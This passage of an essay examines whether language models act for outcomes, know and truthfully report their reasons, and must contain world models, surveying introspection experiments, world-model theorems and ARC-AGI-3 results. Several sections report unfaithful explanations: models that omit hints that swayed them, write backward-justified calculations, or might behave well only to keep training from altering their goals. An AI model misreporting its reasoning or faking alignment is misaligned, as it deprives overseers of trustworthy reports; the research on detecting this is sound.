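A network can act on a prediction without any information about why it acted, and some critics think it needs that information too. One of these critics and Douglas Summers-Stay took part in a 2020 forum exchange about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *All of Douglas Summers-Stay's Comments + Replies* contains part of the exchange. Summers-Stay argued that GPT-2 could turn what it read into concepts, citing its ability to define words, answer questions and write summaries. When he asked it what "decapitated" meant, most of its answers involved killing or cutting something off, but hardly any mentioned a head.

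An anonymous critic replied that GPT-2 did have representations that helped it predict text, but that this wasn't understanding. To understand, the critic argued, a system must also know why it has a belief and "use that knowledge to inform" its actions. The critic compared this to programming languages that let a program handle pieces of its own code as data. Summers-Stay answered that they seemed to agree about what GPT-2 could do but were using the word "understand" differently.

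### Having a reason, knowing it and reporting it

"Represents why it acts" can mean three things. A system *acts for an outcome* if a representation of that outcome causes the act. It has *self-knowledge* if it contains information about what caused the act, in a form it can use. It gives a *true report* if it uses that information to state the cause correctly.

A chess program that searches four moves ahead acts for an outcome. It might move a rook because the search found that this wins a queen. If it then erases the search, nothing in it records why it moved the rook, so it has no self-knowledge. A programmer could make it save the winning line and search again whenever the opponent departs from it. The program would then have information about its own reason and use it, roughly as the critic demanded. If it also printed a comment on each move, picked at random from a chess book, it would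 still have self-knowledge, but most of its reports would be false.

Knowing why you act doesn't require acting to achieve an outcome. Someone who bites their nails out of habit can know this and say so. A network could likewise correctly report that it only reacts.

Showing that one network acts to bring about an outcome is enough to refute the claim that networks only react. The Sokoban network does this without any language, and Claude does it when a rhyme it has not yet written changes the words before it. Summers-Stay had noticed a similar ability in GPT-3 without understanding how it worked. GPT-3 could write a sentence that led up to a prescribed last word.

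If models reliably knew why they act and reported it truthfully, researchers could ask them instead of searching through their activations. Behaviour alone may not reveal a model's reasons, because a model could behave well only to keep training from changing its goals.

### Habits that models can describe

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues gave language models new habits by fine-tuning them on examples that never described the habits, then asked the models about themselves. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the experiments on open models. One model learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. Another learned to write code with security holes. A third learned to get users to say a certain word without saying the word first or revealing this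 aim.

The researchers trained the models by making a minimal change to the weights of a single layer. In a second version, they left the weights unchanged and added one learned direction to the activations. The table shows how often the models' answers about themselves matched the habit.

| Trained habit | Typical question | Minimal training | One added direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing gambles | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% | 100% |
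| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 85% | 87% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% | 66% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 56% | 61% |

The models had never read a description of their habits, so they can't have been repeating one, but they may not have inspected their habits either. A direction that makes risk more attractive could cause a model both to choose the gamble and to answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. The habit and the report would then share a cause without either depending on the other. The directions for gambling and insecure code were almost unrelated, and when the researchers swapped them, only 10–22% of the answers fitted the habit in question. This counts against a general ability to introspect.

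One word is enough to describe a taste for risk. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report more detailed reasons. They had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying an apartment. Each choice was between two options that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height and floor area. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights w between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher total

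w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the option's value on one attribute. The models trained on 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

The researchers then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Without the fine-tuning, the original models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01, so the fine-tuned models weren't just guessing from what buyers usually want.

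Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for new characters whose tastes the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. This last result is harder to interpret, because a model may be able to guess those tastes from common sense about the character.

These are the best results so far for true reports of reasons, but the models may not need introspection to produce them. A model could have learned from the examples that Macbeth likes high ceilings, as a reader might, and then used this fact both to choose and to answer. Its report would still give the real cause of its choice. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspect.

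*Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack. However, a model could make these predictions by working out its answer internally and then reporting the property the researchers asked about, in which case it would be reporting what it was going to do, not why.

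### Planting a concept

A stricter test is to change something inside the model and see whether its report changes to match. Lindsey (2026) did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find a direction for "bread", he recorded the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, added the direction to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

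The model passed if it answered yes before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 20% of the time. When nothing was injected, the standard Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Injecting the same concepts didn't make Opus answer yes to unrelated questions more often, so the injection hadn't simply made it more agreeable. In one failure, the model denied noticing an injection of "ocean" but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept was affecting its words even though it didn't report it.

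In another experiment, Lindsey came closer to asking why a model acted. He showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", for it. When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected the concept of bread while the model was reading the sentence, it more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the concept after the filled-in answer did not have this effect.

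The model's answer must therefore have depended partly on its activations from before the word appeared, which is some evidence that it can know its own intentions. But the model also invented a reason for having thought of bread, so its explanation was false even if it had some record of its earlier intention.

Later work distinguishes detecting an injection from identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected an injection up to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". If the model had partly recognised the injected concepts, we would expect its wrong guesses to resemble them.

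The researchers also replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word itself. This improved its ability to name the concept much more than its ability to notice the injection, which suggests that the two depend on different processes. Some of the yes answers probably weren't detections. With one strong setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as if it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, but the comparison shows that an injection can easily produce a false report.

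*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how another open model, Gemma3-27B, detects injections. One group of features makes the model answer no by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress this group, which lets the model answer yes. Before its training as an assistant, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, the ability to tell the difference appeared at the stage of training that uses comparisons between better and worse answers.

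Assistant training may also teach models to deny what they detect. Removing a direction involved in refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that seemed to detect a change to its own earlier state but did not report it. The researchers injected a concept into a Qwen model with 32 billion weights during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it. The model almost always answered no, and the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. But when the researchers converted activations from intermediate layers directly into word probabilities, they found a clear signal for "yes", which the last few layers weakened. When they added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier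 states, the probability of "yes" in the final answer rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

This model could also pick some injected concepts from a list of nine. It identified programming in nearly every case but never cats or bread. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes its name more likely anyway, so the right choice doesn't prove that the model recognised it. The "yes" signal may also partly reflect uncertainty, because injections shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, compared with at most 39 for questions about injection.

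In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. A system's report about itself must depend on its internal states in a way the input alone can't explain, and the system must represent something about its own representations. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number gets too large would meet only the first condition. They make the same comparison with programming languages that the critic of GPT-2 makes.

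The researchers first re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that were based on their own activations. A simple classifier that received only the input did as well or better, so the models could have done this without any special access to their own activations. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the score from always giving the more common label.

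Researchers added trials to Lindsey's test in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had roughly reproduced his result, often classified these trials as injections too. They still couldn't distinguish text manipulation from injection when "manipulation through the text" was offered as a separate answer. The models may have detected only that something was unusual. The researchers couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey used, and they don't conclude that models can't introspect.

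The critic of GPT-2 also wanted a system to use its self-knowledge when it acts. Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in a modest way. Its features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about the invented Michael Batkin. When researchers activated the features for known answers during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport. Information about what the model knows was affecting its behaviour, although nobody had asked it to report what it knew.

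However, this information isn't very reliable. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write, probably because his name was familiar enough to suppress the apology. According to Lindsey, the mechanism that recognises a known name appears to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about the person. People make a similar mistake when they feel sure they will remember something only because it seems familiar.

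### Explanations that leave out the cause

Claude's account of how it adds 36 and 59 is the clearest example of a false report. Anthropic traced the computation and found that one set of steps estimates the answer at roughly 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

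Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but developed its own method of adding during training. Its training text contains many descriptions of carrying and probably none of the method it uses. Claude clearly misreports how it adds, but this isn't evidence about whether it acts for outcomes, because neither method involves looking ahead.

In a more relevant case from the same research, Claude is asked for the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. If the user suggests an answer, Claude sometimes works backwards and writes intermediate steps that lead to that answer. It presents these steps as an ordinary calculation, which is a false account of how it reached the answer. But the suggested answer did influence the steps it wrote. The response is therefore evidence that Claude can act for an outcome and still misreport how it reached its answer.

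Researchers can test reasoning models more systematically by asking a multiple-choice question, then repeating it with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that reasoning models don't always mention such hints.

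How often a model mentions a hint that influenced its answer depends heavily on the model and the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model has to address harmful hints in writing because, unlike helpful ones, they conflict with the rest of its reasoning.

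*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found false explanations on standard questions too, without artificial hints. One warning sign is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also when asked whether B is longer than A. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and something else, such as a tendency to answer yes, may have caused both answers. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely reliable.

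A model that leaves out a hint may have no information about the hint's influence, or it may have that information and not write it down. Plunkett and colleagues got better results, but they asked directly about each factor, whereas the hint tests measure what models mention unprompted. Models might therefore report some of their reasons fairly well when asked and still leave important ones out of their written reasoning.

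### People and the demand for reasons

People misreport their reasons too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, and none of them mentioned position. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory about why someone would act that way, rather than by observing the actual cause.

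Claude's account of its addition has the same form. It describes a plausible way to get 95, but not the way Claude got it. Lederman and Mahowald also see a parallel with the injection experiments, where a real signal that something is unusual comes with an invented account of what it is.

People's self-reports are sometimes more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues cite a study in which the correlation between people's reported and actual weights reached about 0.80, the highest they know of. The trained GPT models came close to this, which shows that errors in self-report are a weak basis for a sharp distinction between people and networks. It doesn't show that the models know themselves as well as people do, because the tasks differed and the models had practised giving correct reports.

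The shoppers were wrong about what decided their choice, but they still had a concept of stockings and did more than react. They compared the pairs in order to choose one, and they may have come to the shop to buy something. By the same standard, a false explanation from a network is not enough to show that it lacks concepts or doesn't act to bring about outcomes.

The critic's demand for self-knowledge could be fair even if reports are unreliable, but it seems too strong as a condition for having concepts. A network's representation of Texas could meet all four conditions for a concept even if the network didn't know why it believes anything about the state. Similarly, a rat that stops pressing a lever when the food goes bad is acting on what it expects, whether or not it knows where the expectation came from. The demand also risks being circular, because a system needs concepts of belief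 and reason to represent that it believes one thing because of another. If it had to know its reasons before it could have any concepts, it could never acquire these two.

Knowing why one holds a belief helps one correct it. GPT-2 learned from text written over several years, and depending on the prompt, it treated either Barack Obama or Donald Trump as the current president. A person who held both beliefs, and remembered that one came from an old newspaper, would know which to give up. GPT-2 kept no record of where its beliefs came from and had no mechanism for reconciling them. It could have had a good concept of a president and still been unable to identify which name was out of date.

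## Whether success over long horizons requires a world model

The critics' first premise is that a system needs concepts of things and outcomes to do more than react. Mathematicians have studied a related claim, that no system can do well at certain tasks without a model of its surroundings. If that is true, success at those tasks is evidence of a model, and nobody has to look inside the network. The proofs depend heavily on what counts as a model and on which tasks the system must do well.

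### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator meant to keep an outcome steady while conditions vary. They called a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Low entropy means that the outcome is predictable. They proved that if a regulator is optimal and as simple as possible, its action is a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

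In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator that sometimes does one thing and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes, isn't optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always choosing the act whose outcome is already more common. If both acts have the same outcome, the regulator needs only one of them. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one act for each state. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to acts a model, and concluded that a brain that regulates well must learn by forming models of its environment.

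In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth suggests that Conant and Ashby's paper has the most misleading title and summary of any maths paper he has seen. The theorem counts a regulator as a model if its action is a function of the system's state, which is a very low standard. A regulator that copies its input meets it, and so does one that does the same thing in every state. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, agrees that the definition is too permissive for the theorem to be evidence that agents need internal models. The theorem also has an odd measure of success, which is how predictable the outcome is. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, a hunter who always misses would do as well by this measure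 as one who always hits.

Wentworth also repaired the theorem. Suppose a ship's navigator sees the stars at night, has little room for notes, and learns only in the morning which port to steer for. If any two positions require different courses to at least one port, the shortest notes that always suffice record the ship's position, or the probabilities of different positions if the stars leave some doubt. In this version, the regulator must keep a record of the state, which is a world model in roughly the weak sense. But the theorem applies only to optimal regulators that store as little as possible, and a network with billions of weights may be under little pressure to store so little.

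### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a much more demanding definition, in which a world model is an estimate of the transition probabilities Pₛₛ′(a), the chances that act a in state s leads to state s′. This is the part of a world model that Sutton says language models lack. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and act, and never change. The agent has at least two possible acts and can get from any state to any other.

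A goal consists of states to reach or acts to perform, immediately, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can form sequences, and the agent may have a choice of sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out twenty repair steps in order or find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence, which is twenty in this example.

The theorem covers agents that can handle every goal up to some depth n with a failure rate of at most δ. This means that the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time. For n greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ₛₛ′(a) of each transition probability that satisfies

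|P̂ₛₛ′(a) − Pₛₛ′(a)| ≤ √[ 2Pₛₛ′(a)(1 − Pₛₛ′(a)) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If the true probability is 0.3, the goal depth n is 201 and the failure rate δ is 0.1, the estimate is wrong by at most about 0.05. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 gives the same accuracy if n is 1,801, so even an agent that performs badly must carry accurate information if its goals are deep enough. But with n at 201 and δ at 0.1, the error for a rare event, with a probability of one in 10,000, could be ten times that probability.

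To see how the extraction works, suppose that pushing a stiff door opens it with probability 0.3, but we don't know this probability. We ask the agent to push the door ten times, closing it again whenever it opens. If the agent begins with act a, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it begins with act b, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. We need to observe only the agent's first act, not the door.

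| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | More than k |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | More than k |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | More than k |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | At most k |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | At most k |
| 5 | 95.3% | 4.7% | At most k |

An optimal agent switches to "at most k" when k reaches 3, so we estimate the probability as 3/10. It would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, and more tries would narrow this range. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may pick the worse option if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This is true at k = 2 and k = 3, so the agent could switch at 2, 3 or 4, and our estimate could range from 0.2 to 0.4. Each try counts as two sub-goals, reaching the door to push it and getting the required result. The opening act and ten tries together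 make a goal of depth 21.

Repeating this for every state, act and next state gives a complete model. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on an environment with 20 states and 5 acts, which has 2,000 such probabilities. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which put the agents outside the theorem's guarantee.

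However, the researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether a network without a built-in model would acquire one.

The assumption that the agent can always return and try again excludes environments with irreversible mistakes, such as Sokoban and chess, where foresight is most useful.

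### Agents concerned only with the next step

A companion result covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose the goal is for a door to be open at the next step, and the agent can pull a left or a right lever. If an optimal agent pulls the left one, we know that the left lever works at least as well as the right one, but not how well either works. Both might open the door 1% of the time, or 99%. Richens and colleagues proved that even if an agent is optimal at every goal of this kind, we can't use its choices to bound any single transition probability.

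Critics can therefore accept that a system succeeds at any number of one-step tasks and still deny that it has a world model. But by the main theorem, a system that succeeds at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have some information about what its actions lead to. The dispute then depends on whether actual agents succeed at that wide a range of goals.

The theorems depend on which goals an agent can achieve, not on how it learned to, so critics can't class language models as short-sighted agents just because training scored them one token at a time. The companion result also doesn't show that short-sighted agents only react, because an agent that predicted what each lever will do could make the same choices as one with a stored preference for the left lever.

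Neither result shows whether an agent needs a world model to achieve a single distant goal, such as eventually reaching a certain room. Richens and colleagues assume environments without dead ends and goals without deadlines, so an agent that moves at random is certain to reach every room in the end. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't require an agent to know anything about its environment.

Many systems have one fixed task instead of a range of goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is here the number of states and m the number of actions. This is the number of bits needed to write down one action for each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, it is about 46 bits, far too few to specify 2,000 probabilities with any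 precision. Success at one task, even a long one, is therefore much weaker evidence of a world model than success at many.

### Changes in the environment

An agent's surroundings may also change while its task stays the same. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it performs nearly optimally across a large enough set of such changes. The model is exact if the agent is optimal.

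Suppose an agent decides whether to carry an umbrella by looking at a barometer. This works until somebody jams the needle. An agent that knows only that low readings go with rain will then make the wrong choice on some days. To cope with this change and many others, it has to know that air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the general intuition that to control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must know what directly affects the outcome, what affects those things, and so on.

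Richens and colleagues point out that coping with changes of this kind takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a lamp and a bell in a machine always go on together. An agent that knows the probability of every next state can achieve any goal involving them without knowing whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell sets off the lamp. But if somebody disconnects the lamp, the agent needs to know which sets off the other to predict whether the bell will still ring.

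Constantin requires a system to reason about what would happen if it took actions it has not taken. An agent that meets the conditions of either theorem carries information of this kind. But *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that such an agent may know nothing about what would have happened in one particular case. For example, it might know that 70% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it, but not whether a given patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway.

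### Information that no one has to use

Richens and colleagues claim to prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) draws the same distinction for the causal theorem, which doesn't establish whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

For the stiff door, an engineer could calculate the better choice for each k and store the answers in a lookup table: "more than k" for 0, 1 and 2, and "at most k" from 3 upwards. An agent that looked up its first act in this table would switch at k = 3, and we would recover a probability of 0.3 from its choices. That number would have come from the engineer's calculation, much as a compiled policy gets its good choices from the planner that trained it. The agent would be purely reactive, because it would predict nothing.

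A possible reply is that no table could cover every goal. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A system that could handle them all would have to work out its answers from something much more compact, and a world model is the obvious candidate. But I don't find this argument in the proof. Estimating one probability requires only about as many goals as there are values of k, and a table can easily hold those.

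The goals in the proof also require less of an agent than their depth suggests. Cifuentes points out that after the first action, an agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will always return to the door eventually. Only the first choice takes skill, because the agent has to judge which result is more likely. This makes the theorem less surprising, because an agent that reliably picks the better side of bets about a probability must carry information about that probability. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if the agent also had to be quick.

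Behaviour is harder to interpret when nobody knows the agent's goal. Someone who carries an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. *Math for AI safety* notes that the same behaviour fits many combinations of world model and goal. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by setting the goals themselves, which works only if the agent pursues the goals it is given.

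### Weaker assumptions

Real agents may not meet the required success rate on every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suboptimal agent without memory will exceed any fixed limit on its failure rate below 1 once goals are deep enough. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 500 sub-goals does less than 1% as well as possible on the whole sequence. The original theorem still holds, since it sets a maximum depth, but this result makes its condition hard to satisfy for long tasks.

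They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. In a 625-cell maze, they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, and the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. Their error bound is also tighter than the original, at 0.67% versus 5.31% in one comparison. But the check requires knowing each transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, so it is useful for auditing an agent in a simulator and much less useful where nobody knows how the environment works.

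Lu and colleagues also show why failures are hard to interpret. If an agent does badly, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be good. A robot that keeps driving into a dead end would be acting sensibly if the passage were open. As with illegal chess moves, the failure alone doesn't show whether the robot's map or its use of the map is at fault.

Nayebi limits an agent's average shortfall across a set of test goals, rather than its shortfall on every goal. The agent can then fail some goals completely and still reveal an approximate world model. The result applies even to agents that choose partly at random. Cifuentes's result also covers such agents if their failure rate is below one half, because an agent that chose its first action by coin toss would reveal nothing.

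The original theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, which is rarely true outside games. Cifuentes extends it to agents that see only part of the state or none of it, but the goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the hidden probabilities.

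Nayebi's result about memory is more useful for this dispute. Suppose an agent sees a closed drawer and has to bet on whether there is a key inside. After one series of events the chance is 90%, and after another it is 10%, but the drawer looks the same. If the two histories are equally common, an agent that treats them alike will win half its bets on average, while one that distinguishes them can win 90%. Doing well requires keeping a record of what happened earlier, so an agent that responds only to what is in front of it cannot succeed at such tasks.

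This rules out the crudest version of the critics' claim for any agent that succeeds, but the agent could still be reactive. Like the networks Li and Mattar trained, it could keep an accurate record of the key and have a stored habit of betting "yes" whenever the record shows that the key is there.

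## How agents do in unfamiliar environments and long tasks

An agent can get by on stored habits as long as new situations resemble the ones it learned from. Those habits should be of little use in a game where the keys do unfamiliar things and nobody has explained the aim, so an agent that only reacts should fail there or need an enormous amount of trial and error. Two recent benchmarks use this idea.

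### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a collection of turn-based puzzle games on a grid. Players get no rules and no statement of the goal. They have to try actions, work out what each one does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. The games require only very basic knowledge. The official scores come from games that the foundation hasn't published.

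The foundation had about 500 members of the public play the games, without selecting them for puzzle experience. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Agents score higher when they use fewer actions, so pressing keys until something works is a poor strategy.

In spring 2026, two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra solved almost everything. In the table, both scores for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For the other models, the higher scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the scores on a more restrictive test come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

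| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize explains the gap between the two scores. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a "provider adapter", OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

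With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is hard to explain by trial and error. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines, even in games that machines could solve. Astra used a lot of computation between its actions, and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. We would expect an agent that works out consequences before it acts to take few actions and do a lot of computation between them.

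### What the agents write down

Astra's notes are more direct evidence. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what the controls did and what it planned to do next. One note lists three steps in order: extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Another gives the turn number, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it is facing. Marcus says language models lack this kind of record.

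ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes. It then added the rules of combat, a model of how the patrols move, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. The system as a whole therefore had a transition model, used it to search for actions and corrected it from experience. LeCun and Sutton say language models lack these features.

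Other agents work similarly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can have a separate builder turn its understanding of a game into an executable world model, test that model and plan with it. Tycho scored 100%, but on published games that its designers could study. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that uses an open model and has no internet access. It tests guesses about the rules with short runs of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Sutton wants experience to change a system's expectations lastingly. This agent's changes last at least as long as its files, although its weights stay the same.

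Critics could reply that the agents have only learned a routine for unfamiliar games, in which they press each key, see what moves and write it down. They may well have, but this routine doesn't determine which moves solve a particular level, so the agent also has to use what it found out. Researchers could test whether it does by editing its notes, for instance by changing the recorded effect of a key.

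The games are also a narrow kind of unfamiliar environment. Their rules are deterministic, their goals are fixed, and developers can practise on the published games. This practice seems to be of limited help, since ARC Prize reports that one prize winner found that results on the published games didn't reliably predict leaderboard results. The theorem linking broad success to a world model doesn't apply directly to the games, because it concerns many goals in one environment, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player pursues one goal per level.

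### The same model with a better memory

The gap between the two harnesses has led some people to credit the software around the model, as the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) does in the title of *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had made a related point in July about an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

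Memory improved Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. When ARC Prize set the reasoning effort to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter, which keeps track of earlier moves. Raising the effort to the maximum added 27.5 points with the standard harness but only about two with the adapter.

But the score doesn't necessarily come from the harness. In ARC Prize's tests without the adapter, the best score rose from below 1% in spring to 81.2% in November, and most of that rise must be due to better models. What the harness contains also matters. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, objects to harnesses designed for it or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings available to every user. A general memory feature contains no information about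 how a particular game works, so if the system ends up with a correct account of the rules, the network must have worked it out, even if the harness stored it.

The standard harness is also an odd basis for comparing agents with people, who could remember their earlier moves. A person who forgot everything after each move except what was in their own notes would also do worse, but we would still credit them for their successes.

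When Astra writes a maze solver and runs it, the computer does the search, so the system isn't a pure language model. These results therefore don't refute LeCun's claim that a pure language model contains no search. But the claim is less informative about what current agents can do, since they rarely consist of a language model alone.

### Exploring first, answering later

An agent can win a game while knowing only the parts that matter for winning. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether an agent has learned how an environment works in general. They compare this to knowing a kitchen. Someone who cooks there regularly can judge when the food in a covered pot will be done, notice that the knives have moved to a different drawer, and plan the steps of a recipe.

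The WorldTest procedure has two phases. First, the agent explores an environment with no reward or time limit, and can reset the environment at any time. Then it attempts a task in a modified version of the environment. It is told the type of task in advance, but not the details.

AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of growing plants and versions of strategy games. Each world comes with three tasks:

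- In *masked-frame prediction*, the agent watches a sequence with parts hidden and picks the missing part of the last picture from six options.
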